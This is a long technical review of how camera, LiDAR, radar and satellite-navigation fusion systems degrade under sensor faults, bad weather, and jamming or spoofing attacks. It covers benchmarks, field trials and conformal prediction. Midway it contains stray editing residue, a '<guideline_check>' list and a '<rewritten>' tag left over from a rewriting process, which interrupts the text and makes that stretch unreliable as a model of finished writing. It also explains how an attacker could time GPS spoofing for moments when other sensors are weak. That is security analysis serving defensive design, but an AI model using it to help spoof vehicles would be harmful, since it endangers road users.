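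The fused detectors tested without any LiDAR data all scored 0, and Zhang and colleagues later found the same collapse in other detectors. When LiDAR covered only the front 120 degrees, TransFusion's mAP fell from 66.9 to 20.3, below the 34.9 of a camera-only detector. Its NDS fell less, from 70.9 to 45.8, so it kept 65 percent of its NDS but only 30 percent of its mAP. Losing every camera except the front one lowered its mAP by only 2.5 points.

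One of the seven faults can occur while every sensor is working. On a rainy day, a black car may return almost no laser light while a white car beside it returns a normal signal. Yu and colleagues simulated this by deleting each object's LiDAR points with a probability of one half. TransFusion's score dropped by about half, to 34.6, although the objects were still visible in the camera images. It apparently missed most of the objects whose points had been deleted. Since the LiDAR still works, a check on its health would not catch this problem.

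The later benchmarks added more faults, and then combinations of them.

| Benchmark | Kinds of fault | Severities | Main addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes-R (2022) | 7 | Vary by fault | Faults taken from real vehicles |
| nuScenes-C (2023) | 27 | 5 | A much wider range, including vehicle motion |
| MultiCorrupt (2024) | 10 | 3 | Fog and snow that match in camera and LiDAR data |
| MSC-Bench (2025) | 16 | 3 | Camera and LiDAR faults together; map building |

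Dong (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions*, sorted the 27 faults of nuScenes-C into weather, sensor, motion, object and alignment problems. Dong found that motion faults did the most damage to every model. Detectors that fused camera and LiDAR data were more robust than the others, while camera-only detectors were extremely vulnerable to corrupted images. The benchmark is still used, for instance in *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026).

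Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *MultiCorrupt* that the transformer detector CMT held up best, keeping an average of 86.5 percent of its clean NDS across ten faults. DeepInteraction kept 79.5 percent, and three others kept 82 to 83. The researchers attribute CMT's lead to keeping the two sensors' data separate until late in the process and to hiding sensors during training. DeepInteraction mixes the data early, so bad data from either sensor affects everything after that point. TransFusion, which searches the LiDAR data first, is especially sensitive to LiDAR faults.

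These explanations are plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate them. CMT also has a different camera network and processes 1,600-by-640-pixel images, which have more than five times as many pixels as BEVFusion's, so part of its lead may come from better use of the camera. Beemelmanns and colleagues want further tests of whether hiding sensors during training helps other designs.

### Two faults at once

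*MSC-Bench* (Hao, Liu and colleagues) tested ten single faults and six combinations, pairing each of two camera faults with each of three LiDAR faults. The table gives the percentage, averaged over the three severities, of its clean NDS that each detector kept when it lost two to five of its six cameras, 8 to 20 of its 32 laser beams, or both.

| Detector | Cameras lost | Beams lost | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
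| CMT | 72 | 65 | 48 |
| IS-Fusion | 69 | 47 | 38 |
| DeepInteraction | 62 | 45 | 34 |
| SparseFusion | 66 | 41 | 42 |
| TransFusion | 72 | 40 | 38 |
| BEVFusion | 64 | 30 | 30 |

IS-Fusion scored best on clean data but was clearly less robust than CMT, so a ranking on clean data is a poor guide to behaviour under faults.

When camera loss was added to LiDAR beam loss, CMT lost another 17 points, more than any other detector, probably because it had been using its cameras to make up for the damaged LiDAR. SparseFusion and TransFusion hardly changed, which suggests that they were already getting little from their cameras. The drop from a second fault is therefore a misleading measure of robustness on its own, and detectors are better compared by their remaining scores.

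BEVFusion's results look suspicious. In all six pairs of scores, adding a camera fault to a LiDAR fault changed the result by no more than 0.01 points, yet losing the cameras alone cut its score by more than a third. A mistake in the set-up, such as leaving out the cameras in every run with a LiDAR fault, would produce these figures, although a detector could in principle stop using its cameras as soon as the LiDAR is damaged. Hao and colleagues also use BEVFusion as the baseline for calculating the other detectors' relative robustness.

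They also tested four models that draw a map of lanes, crossings and road edges, for which the cameras mattered more. One model, GeMap, kept 89 percent of its clean score after losing laser beams but only 46 percent after losing cameras. In simulated snow, which hides road markings, all four kept between 20 and 24 percent. A car that runs both kinds of software cannot use a single ranking of its sensors, because a loss that barely affects one function may disable the other.

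### How well the benchmarks agree

MultiCorrupt and MSC-Bench use the same settings for fog and snow, and most of their results match. BEVFusion kept 75 percent of its NDS in fog in both, and 77 and 75 percent in snow. (DeepInteraction is an exception, with 58 percent in fog in one and 75 in the other.)

The benchmarks disagree badly about broken sensors. When Beemelmanns and colleagues cut the LiDAR to 16, 8 or 4 beams, BEVFusion kept 68 percent of its score. In MSC-Bench it kept only 30 percent, even though at least 12 beams always remained. BEVFusion also kept 64 percent in MSC-Bench after losing some of its cameras, but 84 percent of its mAP after losing all of them in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. The difference may lie in how each program represents a missing sensor, since several detectors handle a black image worse than no image. Whatever the cause, percentages from different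 benchmarks are comparable only if the software simulates the fault in the same way.

Benchmark designers also choose how severe to make each simulated condition. For nuScenes-C, Dong (2023) set snowfall rates from 0.2 to 7.29, presumably in millimetres per hour. MultiCorrupt uses 5, 35 and 70 millimetres per hour, so its mildest snow would be close to the heaviest in nuScenes-C.

Which LiDAR points are lost can matter more than how many. When Beemelmanns and colleagues deleted 70 to 90 percent of the points at random, BEVFusion kept 87 percent of its NDS. It kept only 68 percent when they removed whole beams, even though this deleted a smaller share of the points on average, about 71 percent. Random deletion thins out an object's points everywhere, but missing beams leave wide gaps where a distant pedestrian can disappear.

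### Blocking one sensor at a time

Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, tested the same detector in more detail. They simulated dirty cameras by blurring parts of each image, using outlines of real dirt from another dataset, and simulated an obstructed LiDAR by deleting points at random. The simulated dirt lowered the fused score from 68.5 to 65.7 mAP, a loss of 4.1 percent. Deleting 90 percent of the LiDAR points lowered it to 50.1, a loss of 26.8 percent.

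The simulated dirt, a blurred patch on the camera image, lowered the score of a camera-only version by 41 percent, and deleting 90 percent of the LiDAR data lowered that of a LiDAR-only version by 47 percent. The two faults were thus about equally severe for a detector that depended on the affected sensor. The fused detector's score fell by 4 percent with the camera fault and 27 percent with the LiDAR fault, which shows that it relies mainly on LiDAR.

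The result still depends on the dose, as their mAP scores for LiDAR loss with clean cameras show.

| LiDAR points deleted | 0% | 30% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR only | 64.7 | 62.6 | 56.9 | 54.7 | 48.1 | 34.1 |
| Camera and LiDAR | 68.5 | 67.3 | 64.0 | 62.9 | 59.1 | 50.1 |

Losing 30 percent of the LiDAR points reduced the fused detector's performance less than dirty cameras did. Nearly half of the total performance drop came when point loss rose from 80 to 90 percent. An engineer who tested only moderate point loss would conclude that the system barely needs its LiDAR.

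BEVFusion also stayed above the performance floor in these tests. With 90 percent of the LiDAR points removed, it scored 50.1, while the camera-only version scored 35.6 with clean images. With dirty cameras, it scored one point more than the LiDAR-only version. The drop to 0 in other tests occurred when the LiDAR was missing completely, so keeping even a tenth of the points can greatly help a network that depends on LiDAR input.

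Real fog removes mainly distant points and adds false ones nearby, so deleting points at random probably understates the loss of range and does not test false points.

*Exploring Sensor Impact and Architectural Robustness in Adverse Weather on BEV Perception* (2025), a University of Limerick study, obstructed radar as well as cameras and LiDAR. The models mark which parts of the ground around the car contain vehicles or belong to the road. Their score is the overlap between the marked and true areas, divided by the total area the two cover. With obstructed cameras, BEVCar scored 45.6 percent for vehicles, against 37.9 and 36.0 for two other models. Transformer designs were consistently more robust than designs that use geometry to place image data on the ground plan.

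In the study, models that start from each cell of the ground grid and look up the matching part of the image also appeared to do better than models that estimate a depth for every pixel and project it outwards. This is likely because blur spoils the depth estimate, which puts the pixel's data in the wrong place. But the scores with obstructed cameras do not separate robustness from general quality, because a model that was better to begin with can lose more and still score higher.

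### Recordings of real fog, rain and snow

Real bad weather affects every sensor at once, in ways that a programmer simulating faults may not think of. *K-Radar* (2022) presents 35,000 frames of driving data recorded with a LiDAR, cameras around the car, and a radar that measures height as well as distance, direction and speed. People labelled 93,300 objects in five classes, up to 120 metres away. The recordings include fog, rain and snow, and *Enhanced K-Radar* (2023) lists city and suburban roads, alleyways and motorways among the locations. Paek and Kong's heavy-snow scores come from this dataset.

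text is one paragraph, as requested, and avoids "the authors of ..." and similar phrases.
- All figures, the citation and its attribution are preserved.
- The visibility range still applies to the road samples, not the chamber samples.
- The last sentence states the contrast literally and doesn't end on a quotable line.
- There are no em dashes, colons, fragments or imperatives.
</guideline_check>

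<rewritten>
The Seeing Through Fog dataset, also known as DENSE, comes from more than 10,000 kilometres of driving in northern Europe. According to *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025), it holds about 12,000 samples from the road, with fog that limited visibility to between 20 and 100 metres, and 1,500 more from a fog chamber. In a chamber, unlike on a road, researchers can keep the scene fixed and change only the fog.

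The main weakness of road recordings is that the clear and snowy scenes differ in more than the weather. Paek and Kong's system, using radar alone, scored almost 16 points higher in heavy snow than in normal weather. Snow does not improve radar, so the snowy scenes must have been easier for it, perhaps because they had less traffic or simpler roads. Comparing sensors within the same weather avoids this problem, so Paek and Kong's finding that radar helps the fused system most in heavy snow is more reliable than any comparison of clear and snowy scores.

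Real bad-weather recordings are also hard to label, because people have to find the objects in the recorded data. A car that neither the camera nor the LiDAR captured may get no label, and the detector is then not penalized for missing it. Simulated faults avoid this problem because the labels come from the clean recording. Beemelmanns and colleagues also chose simulation because the existing bad-weather datasets cover few kinds of scene and differ too much from the standard datasets.

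### Whether simulated weather predicts real weather

The best direct evidence comes from models that assign each pixel in a camera image to a category such as road, car or person. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compares many such models' scores on artificially damaged images with their scores on ACDC, a collection of real images taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. Across models, the average score on damaged images had a correlation of 0.76 with the ACDC score, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none.

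| Condition | Correlation between simulated and real scores |
|---|---|
| Snow | 0.87 |
| Fog | 0.68 |
| Night | 0.27 |

Squaring the correlation between two scores gives the share of the variation in one that the other accounts for. Models' scores in simulated snow account for about 75 percent of the variation in their scores in real snow. The share is 46 percent for fog, and only 7 percent when altered brightness stands in for night. Changing the brightness does not reproduce the headlights, reflections and camera noise of a dark street.

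*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) concludes from the same kind of comparison that simulated damage is a reliable substitute for real bad weather, so researchers do not need to photograph it. The figures support only the narrower conclusion that a model which beats others in simulation will probably beat them outdoors. A high correlation does not mean that the scores themselves are similar. If every model lost 10 points in simulated snow and 40 in real snow, the correlation would be perfect, but the simulation would dangerously underestimate the loss.

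These results also cover only cameras. To test fusion, a simulation has to degrade the camera, LiDAR and radar data in the right proportions, because a fused system's output depends on which sensor is better at that moment. If simulated fog degrades the LiDAR data slightly less than real fog would, a design that depends on LiDAR will look more robust than it is. A benchmark can reasonably guide the choice between two designs, at least for snow, but an operator can't use it to determine how dense fog may become before a car must stop.

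### Robots in darkness, corridors and tunnels

Tests of localisation, in which a robot works out its own position, are closer to real operation because errors carry over from one moment to the next. Tian and colleagues recorded a wheeled robot in the dark, in a long corridor, on slippery ground and without satellite reception, and added simulated tunnels. They measured the typical distance between the estimated and the true path.

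In the dark recording, Ultra-Fusion was off by 4.8 metres with a camera and an inertial sensor. Adding wheel sensors reduced the error to 1.2 metres, and adding LiDAR as well reduced it to 8 centimetres. LiDAR supplies its own light, and most of the LiDAR systems tested also had little trouble in the dark.

The corridor is harder for a LiDAR, even when the sensor works perfectly. Between two long, plain walls, each scan looks like the last, so the scans show the robot's distance from the walls but not how far it has travelled along them. FAST-LIO2, an established system that combines LiDAR and inertial data, failed there. Ultra-Fusion uses the surfaces in each scan to calculate how well they determine the robot's movement in every direction, and reduces the LiDAR's influence if one direction is poorly determined. Its error was 17 centimetres with LiDAR and inertial data, and 3 centimetres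 with the addition of wheel sensors, which measure the missing distance. Adding a camera instead of the wheel sensors raised the error to 47 centimetres. A robot that has lost information needs a sensor that measures the missing quantity, and adding another kind of sensor may not help.

During the satellite outage, the versions with LiDAR stayed within 8 centimetres of the true path, while those with cameras but no LiDAR were 6 to 7 metres off. Checking the quality of satellite positions before using them reduced the error in one test from 2.8 to 1.8 metres. On a drive of more than half an hour, good satellite positions cut the error from 17.4 to 8.5 metres. In the more difficult of two simulated tunnels, Ultra-Fusion was about 2 metres off, while the best of three competing systems was 14 metres off.

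The most informative test compared results with and without the reliability checks, using the same sensors. The LiDAR checks reduced the average error by 75 percent, the wheel checks by 41 percent and the camera checks by 36 percent. Comparisons with other systems are weaker evidence because Tian and colleagues designed both the system and the main benchmark. The averages also depend on a rule that counts each failed run as an error of 150 metres. FAST-LIO2 averaged 31.5 metres over ten recordings, but 30 of those metres came from two failures. Its error was about half a metre or less on seven of the other eight recordings.

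### What average scores hide

Detection scores have similar problems. In nuScenes, mAP is an average over ten object classes, so traffic cones count as much as pedestrians. It also gives no extra weight to objects in the car's path. Yu and colleagues reported that MVX-Net, a fused detector, lost 13 points without its front camera and 15 without its rear one, but losing the front camera is far more dangerous when the car is driving forwards.

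Range matters for the same reason. In one scene from Kumar and colleagues, a detector using only the thinned-out LiDAR data missed a distant object and found it five samples later, once it was closer. The samples are half a second apart, so the delay was 2.5 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 35 metres. With the camera added, the detector found the object immediately. They chose this single scene as an illustration, but a designer can compare the 35 metres with a braking distance, which isn't possible with a drop in mAP.

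Like the scores in the neural-network experiments, these benchmark scores do not show whether the system's confidence fell when it became less reliable. mAP uses confidence only to rank detections. If a fault doubled a detector's error rate but left its stated confidence at 90 percent, mAP would reflect the added errors but not the overconfidence.

Most simulated faults also last for the whole recording, so they have no onset. Yu and colleagues came closest with a test in which the data froze, either in scattered frames or in a continuous run. Scores fell roughly in proportion to the share of frozen frames, and with half of the LiDAR frames frozen, TransFusion kept half of its mAP. On the road, the arrangement of those frames would matter a great deal. A tracker can predict where objects are during many half-second gaps, but if the same number of frames freeze in one run, the car may drive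 for ten seconds on outdated data. Yu and colleagues report that a real sensor's data can stay frozen for over a minute. A benchmark for such faults would have to measure how long the software takes to detect the freeze.

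## Tests under jamming and spoofing

Benchmarks apply each fault by a fixed rule, whereas an attacker can choose the moment, the sensor and the form of the fault. In Paek and Kong's experiments, losing the radar lowered the fused detector's score by half a point in normal weather and by almost nine points in heavy snow. If a car spends 2 percent of its driving time in heavy snow, a radar that fails at random lowers the score by less than 0.7 points on average, while an attacker who waits for heavy snow to disable the radar lowers it by almost nine points each time.

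An attacker can also shape a false signal to pass the software's consistency tests, for example by making it drift slowly. A broken sensor would drift slowly enough to pass only by chance, so failure rates from ordinary use are a poor guide to the risk of attack.

Xiao and colleagues reviewed published attacks on sensors and found that many work only over short distances or require detailed knowledge of the target. Even a false reading that reaches the computer may have little effect. Many machines use feedback control, continually correcting their movements using sensor readings, which makes flight controllers insensitive to most false oscillations faster than about five per second. However, feedback can also magnify an attack. A camera stabiliser that receives false motion data will shake the camera by correcting for movements that never happened.

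### Camera and radar under attack

*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* reports tests of five fusion networks on the nuScenes recordings. Two of them, RADIANT and CRN, detect objects, and the other three, RC-PDA, Cam&mmWave and DORN, estimate the distance to every point in the camera image. The researchers attacked one sensor at a time, in software, and assumed the attacker does not know the network's internals. Eight camera attacks blurred or distorted the image, and three radar attacks falsified distances, added false points or removed real ones.

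The table shows how much six of these attacks, at their strongest, changed mAP for the two detectors and average distance error for two of the other networks.

| Attack | RADIANT (mAP) | CRN (mAP) | Cam&mmWave (error) | DORN (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera: even blur | −25% | −25% | +417% | +96% |
| Camera: vertical motion blur | −25% | −25% | +412% | +333% |
| Camera: lens distortion | −26% | −23% | +280% | +76% |
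| Radar: false distances | −4% | −8% | +13% | +17% |
| Radar: 50% extra false points | −2% | −7% | +2% | +1% |
| Radar: 70% of points removed | −3% | −3% | +3% | +2% |

Each percentage compares a network's score under attack with its score on clean data in the same set of tests. The original scores are not comparable across the two sets, because CRN's clean score was 47.3 in the camera tests and 57.5 in the radar tests.

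The researchers conclude that moderate camera attacks are enough to cause severe failures. The mildest vertical motion blur raised Cam&mmWave's error by 251 percent, but this was the largest increase among the three distance-estimation networks. DORN's error roughly doubled, and RC-PDA's rose by less than half. The same blur lowered the two detectors' scores by 14 and 20 percent.

The detectors' scores may also understate the damage. The camera attacks altered only the front camera's images. At full strength, seven of the eight left RADIANT with almost the same score, between 27.0 and 27.2, although they distort an image in quite different ways. This would be expected if each of these attacks made the front view useless and the remaining score came from the other five cameras. If so, the 25 percent drop is roughly the effect of losing one camera, and stronger attacks on that camera could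 not lower the score further. Detection straight ahead of the car would then be far worse than the average score indicates.

Radar attacks did little harm because these networks first find candidate objects in the camera image, then keep only the radar points that match a candidate, which removes most false points. The same filter probably prevents the radar from adding a real object that the camera has missed. The networks' resistance to radar attacks is therefore partly a sign of modality dominance by the camera.

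The radar tests were also fairly mild. None removed all the radar data, and they were designed to lower the overall score rather than to create or hide a particular object. The results do not show how the detectors would respond to false radar points arranged to look like a lorry when the camera image also appears to contain one.

### An untested proposal for switching paths

The same paper proposes a design that would shift between fused and single-sensor paths, and states that nobody has yet evaluated it. The software would estimate how reliable the camera and radar each are and check whether they agree. For distance, it would divide the difference between their estimates by the sum of their stated uncertainties. If the camera places a car at 40 metres, give or take 2, and the radar places it at 30 metres, give or take 0.5, the result is 10/2.5, or 4, which signals a conflict.

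This check depends on the stated uncertainties. If blur raises the camera's uncertainty from 2 to 8 metres, the result falls to about 1.2 and the conflict seems to disappear. This is harmless as long as the software also reduces the camera's weight. It is more dangerous when the camera is wrong but its stated uncertainty stays low. The check should detect this error if the radar is still accurate.

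When the camera and radar disagree, the disagreement alone does not show which one is wrong. One proposal is to predict the current scene from the previous few moments and check which sensor departs further from the prediction. A small network would then assign weights to three paths, one using the camera alone, one relying mainly on radar and one using both. Under a severe attack, most of the weight would move to the path that still works.

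Like attention weights, these weights would show only how the sensors compare, so deciding when to slow the car would still require an absolute measure of sensor quality. The design also needs a path that works mainly from radar, which is missing from detectors that first look for objects in the camera image. The researchers want future tests to use kinds of attack not seen in training and to record whether the system shifts weight away from the sensor under attack.

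### Whether fusion helps against attack

All five networks in the camera-radar tests fused the two sensors, so the results cannot show whether a camera alone would have done better or worse. An earlier benchmark, *Unity is Strength?* (Jin, Lu and colleagues, 2024), examined whether fusion makes detectors more robust. It tested seven fused detectors and five single-sensor ones, using five kinds of LiDAR attack and six kinds of camera attack.

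*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* compared networks that fuse camera and LiDAR data with networks that use only one of these sensors. The fused networks were usually more robust when one sensor was attacked. The usual defence is to train a network on attacked examples, but training against attacks on one sensor often reduced robustness, including robustness to attacks on the other sensor.

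A fused detector can still be easy to attack, even if it is harder to attack than a single-sensor one. In *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023), printed patterns that affected only the camera lowered the average mAP of camera-LiDAR fusion detectors from 82 to 35. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model in Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2023), adding a limited number of false LiDAR points above a car made a fused detector miss it, although the camera image still showed the car clearly.

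One attack can also affect both the camera and the LiDAR. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) describes a specially shaped object that driving software failed to detect with either sensor. The attack succeeded in over 90 percent of cases across several kinds of object and fusion method. This is a deliberate common-cause failure, so comparing the camera with the LiDAR does not expose it.

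### When one sensor carries the result

Xiao and colleagues describe two views of sensor redundancy that seem to conflict. Many papers on sensor attacks recommend using several sensors as a defence, because software can compare them and reject the one that disagrees. Attacking them all at once is hard, since even different models of motion sensor usually respond to different interference. In other experiments, however, spoofing a single sensor was enough to control the fused result. One of these experiments tested a driving system that combined GPS, LiDAR and inertial data. When the LiDAR and inertial measurements were both very uncertain, the system relied mainly on GPS, and a false GPS signal could control the estimated position.

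A simple calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose a car's LiDAR and inertial sensors together give its position with a typical error of 0.2 metres, and its satellite receiver has a typical error of 1 metre. Inverse-variance weighting gives the satellite position a weight of 4 percent. The 1 percent consistency test rejects satellite positions more than about 2.6 metres from the other estimate. A false position at that limit moves the fused position by 10 centimetres.

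If the car now enters a stretch of road with few features, and the error of the LiDAR and inertial estimate grows to 3 metres, the weight of the satellite position rises to 90 percent. The limit of the test also widens to 8.1 metres, because the software allows for larger disagreements. A false position at that limit moves the fused result by more than 7 metres and, with ordinary noise, still passes the test about half the time. An attacker who knows the road can wait for that stretch, where the false signal has more influence and the check is weaker.

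Cross-checking protects a system if at least one unaffected sensor measures the same quantity accurately enough to expose the false value, and a third source or a prediction shows which sensor to reject. The sensors must also be separate in practice. Xiao and colleagues note that redundancy does not help against interference that travels through shared wiring, which can reach every sensor. If the other sensors are weak, or the fusion method always favours one sensor, an attacker needs to deceive only the dominant one.

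Designers can test for vulnerability to spoofing in advance by calculating, for each stage of a journey, how far the largest false value that passes the checks would shift the fused result. If that shift would be unsafe, the car should slow down or stop using the sensor, even if there is no sign of an attack yet.

### Field trials in Norway

Most countries forbid broadcasting interference on satellite-navigation frequencies, so researchers have few chances to test receivers against it outdoors. Jammertest, an annual event on the Norwegian island of Andøya, provides one. According to the organisers' paper, *Jammertest* (2026), the event began with a pilot in 2021, and mountains shield the mainland from the signals. Over 300 people now take part, with equipment that includes cars, drones and helicopters. The event's head says in the European Space Agency article *Navigating through interference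 at Jammertest* that the goal is for every receiver to be knocked out at some point.

Outside the tests, jamming disrupts satellite navigation almost daily in Finnmark, Norway's northernmost county, according to *Jamming*, from the Norwegian defence research institute (FFI).

The organisers do not collect information about participants' weaknesses. They rely on participants to publish their own findings, so the published results probably favour equipment that did well.

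Receivers do not always identify the attack correctly. *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost COTS Receivers* (2025) compares the warnings of several cheap receivers with the times when the organisers were jamming. The warnings were 99 percent accurate for one kind of jamming and 95 percent for two others, but one receiver dropped to 50 percent because it often reported jamming as spoofing. This error matters because the last position before jamming blocks the signal is usually still good, whereas after spoofing, the software that uses the warning may also have to discard positions it accepted earlier.

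Jamming can look like spoofing. *Cyber-resilience for marine navigation by information fusion and change detection* (2022) points out that a jammed receiver may keep repeating its last position. On a ship moving at 10 metres per second, the repeated position is 300 metres wrong after 30 seconds, and the error grows exactly as it would if a spoofer were dragging the position backwards at the ship's speed. On a ship at anchor, the repeated position stays correct, so comparing positions would not reveal that the receiver has failed.

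The receiver manufacturer u-blox says its product delivered stable positions at Jammertest 2025 while part of the frequency range was jammed, and that it flagged the interference. The company advises users to treat such positions with caution. This is graceful degradation in the strict sense, although the evidence comes from the company that sells the receiver. Not every design uses the remaining signals as well. RNT Foundation's *First Results* (2022) reports early feedback from the 2022 event suggesting that giving GPS priority over other satellite systems was a problem.

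In *Trends and Challenges in Next-Generation GNSS Interference Management* (2025), a spoofed receiver reported a false time and position, and soon returned to normal when the attack ended. The test organisers distinguish coherent spoofing, which continues the real signals with only a slight shift, from incoherent spoofing, in which the receiver suddenly finds a different set of satellites. Software can detect the start of an incoherent attack more easily because the false signals match the real ones less closely.

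#### A drone with a visual backup

*GNSS-Denied Architecture for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Train García, de Frutos Carro and colleagues, 2026) describes a test flight of a 10-kilogram drone at Jammertest 2025. The drone's navigation software compared the satellite position with readings from inertial, magnetic and air-data sensors. The organisers first jammed the satellite signals and then broadcast a false position. The software reported spoofing and stopped using the satellite receiver, and the drone followed its planned route for the rest of the flight.

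Template matching, the backup that made this possible, compares the camera's view with stored images of known places. It can correct the position fully only after an earlier flight over the same area with working satellite navigation, so the drone was over familiar ground. The false signal was also easy to recognise, because it gave a fixed position with almost no speed while the drone was flying at 15 to 30 metres per second. A false path close to the real one would have been harder to recognise. Train García and colleagues, all of whom work for the company that makes the system, give no position error for this flight.

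Another way to test aircraft is to simulate the interference on board. *A real/fast-time simulator for impact assessment of spoofing & jamming attacks* (2024) describes flights in which a computer on a light aircraft simulated about three minutes of spoofing and, later, more than two minutes of jamming. The test is safer because the computer did not control the flight, but for the same reason it cannot show how a wrong position would alter the aircraft's path and therefore the next measurements.

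### How far backup navigation drifts

Without satellite corrections, an inertial system drifts faster and faster. If an accelerometer reads 0.01 metres per second squared too high, about a thousandth of gravity, the speed error grows steadily and the position error grows with the square of time. The position error is 18 metres after one minute and about 1.8 kilometres after ten.

Additional sensors slow this growth. Train García and colleagues report an error of 4 percent of the distance travelled for their inertial navigation, which also uses air-data sensors. Visual odometry, which measures movement by comparing successive camera images, has an error of about 1 percent. The table converts these rates into metres for a drone flying at 20 metres per second.

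| Time without satellites | Distance flown | Inertial error (4%) | Visual odometry error (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1.2 km | 48 m | 12 m |
| 10 minutes | 12 km | 480 m | 120 m |
| 30 minutes | 36 km | 1,440 m | 360 m |

These are averages, and a particular flight may do better or worse, but they help in planning a fallback. If a drone must stay within 100 metres of its route, inertial navigation would suffice for about two minutes and visual odometry for about eight.

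Methods that recognise a place can remove the accumulated error. Map matching compares the camera's view with satellite images, and terrain matching compares the height of the ground below with a stored elevation map. In recordings that Train García and colleagues processed after the flights, map matching had an average error of 31 metres over a 36-kilometre route, and terrain matching 239 metres over 187 kilometres. They also express these results as about 0.1 percent of the distance flown, which is misleading because an error that the software keeps correcting does not grow with distance. The same 31 metres would be about 3 percent of a one-kilometre route.

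Each of these backups is unreliable in different conditions. Visual odometry needs enough light and overlapping images. Map matching works poorly over sea and desert, and terrain matching works poorly over flat land. An attacker who jams satellite navigation at night over calm water therefore removes the main sensor when most of these backups are weakest. An estimate of how long a drone can continue should count only the backups that will work at that place and time.

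Ground-based radio signals can give a position that does not drift. ESA's *NAVISP Demonstrates VDES-R Accuracy in GNSS-Interfered Romanian Waters* describes a sea trial off Romania in which a maritime radio system kept position errors below 10 metres under real interference. When officers once checked the system's position against radar, the two agreed closely.

A radio backup may also rely on satellites. *Guardian Positioning System (GPS) for Location Based Services* (2025) reports that Jammertest 2024 also disrupted the timing of mobile-phone base stations and the crowd-sourced databases that phones use to locate themselves from nearby networks. A phone that switches from satellites to these networks could therefore lose both to the same attack. In the paper's experiments, false satellite and network data together moved a phone's estimated position towards a false path. The researchers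 found it difficult to take over the satellite position smoothly without jamming it first, so a sudden outage followed by a strong signal is a reason to distrust the new position.

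## Experiments on whether models and operators notice the loss

A system that has lost a sensor can remain fairly accurate and still mislead its users, because its stated confidence may not fall along with its accuracy. Researchers test models by comparing their stated confidence with how often they are right, and test operators by checking whether they rely less on an automated aid when it becomes less reliable.

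A system is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a system with a camera and a LiDAR classifies the objects ahead of a car, reports 90 percent confidence each time, and is right 90 times in 100. The LiDAR then fails, and accuracy falls to 70 percent while confidence stays at 90. The system now makes 30 errors in every 100 decisions, although its users expect 10. If the planning software slows the car only when confidence drops below 80 percent, the car keeps its speed. If confidence had also fallen to 70 percent, the system would have made just as many errors, but the car would have slowed down.

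Pooling all the decisions can hide overconfidence when a sensor is missing. If the LiDAR is missing 10 percent of the time, the system is right 88 percent of the time overall, only 2 points below its stated confidence of 90 percent. Lowering the stated confidence to 88 percent throughout would remove this average error, but the system would still overstate its accuracy by 18 points whenever the LiDAR was missing. Engineers therefore need to check calibration separately for each combination of working sensors.

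### How conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction turns a model's output into a range of values, or a set of possible answers, that contains the true one with a chosen probability. It works with any model and any distribution of errors. *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values* (Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues, 2023) describes a version called split conformal prediction. The steps below apply it to a model that estimates the distance to the car ahead, with a target probability of 90 percent.

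1. Engineers set aside some scenes with known distances, which they do not use for training. Suppose there are 99.
2. They run the trained model on these scenes and record the size of each error.
3. They sort the 99 errors and take the 90th smallest, say 1.6 metres. In general, with n scenes, they take the error at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.
4. When the model later estimates 40 metres, the software reports a range of 38.4 to 41.6 metres.

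If the new scene comes from the same mix of conditions as the other 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when all the errors are sorted by size. The error therefore has a 90 percent chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest of the other 99.

For a classifier, the error score can be one minus the probability the model gave the correct class. The software then lists every class whose score is at or below the threshold, for instance "car or lorry", and a longer list means more uncertainty.

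### Why the average can hide a lost sensor

Zaffran and colleagues proved that this guarantee still holds when data are missing, whatever the cause and with almost any method of filling the gaps. But it holds only on average over all cases, and results for cases with a missing sensor can fall far short of the target.

In the earlier LiDAR and camera example, the typical error was 0.89 metres for the fused distance and 2 metres for the camera alone. Suppose the LiDAR is missing in 10 percent of scenes, both in the calibration data and on the road, and the software always switches correctly to the camera. The table shows how often the reported range would contain the true distance.

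| Method | Both sensors | LiDAR missing | All scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One range for all scenes | 93% (±1.65 m) | 59% (±1.65 m) | 90% |
| Separate ranges | 90% (±1.5 m) | 90% (±3.3 m) | 90% |

When the software uses one range for all scenes, that range contains the true distance in 90 percent of scenes overall, as intended, but in only 59 percent of the scenes without LiDAR. The overall figure stays at 90 percent because the rate is slightly higher than that in the other scenes. If the engineers had calibrated only on scenes with both sensors, the range would contain the true distance in just 54 percent of the scenes without LiDAR.

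How much wider the range should become depends on which sensor is missing. Zaffran and colleagues worked this out for a simple model, in which the unknown quantity is a weighted sum of normally distributed inputs plus noise. With one input missing, the narrowest valid 90 percent range has a width of

3.29 × √(b²v + s²)

Here b is the weight of the missing input, v is the variance in that input that the remaining inputs cannot predict, and s² is the variance of the noise. The range therefore widens most when the missing input has a large weight and the others predict it poorly. Losing one of two identical cameras would barely widen the range.

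A model given a list of its missing inputs may still understate its uncertainty. Zaffran and colleagues supplied such a list in simulations with ten inputs, each missing 20 percent of the time. The standard method's prediction ranges hardly widened as more inputs went missing, and their coverage (the share that contained the true value) fell below the target. More training data reduced the problem, which arises because the method calculates a single correction for all 1,023 possible patterns of loss, most of which are rare in the data.

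The remedy is to delete from the calibration cases whatever inputs the new case lacks, such as LiDAR data. The software then runs the model on those cases again and uses the resulting errors to set the range for the new prediction. One variant uses only calibration cases that can be made to lack exactly the same inputs as the new case. The other keeps all of them, including some that end up with more missing data than the new case, so its ranges tend to be too wide. In the simulations, the first variant reached 90 percent coverage both with all the inputs present and with only one left.

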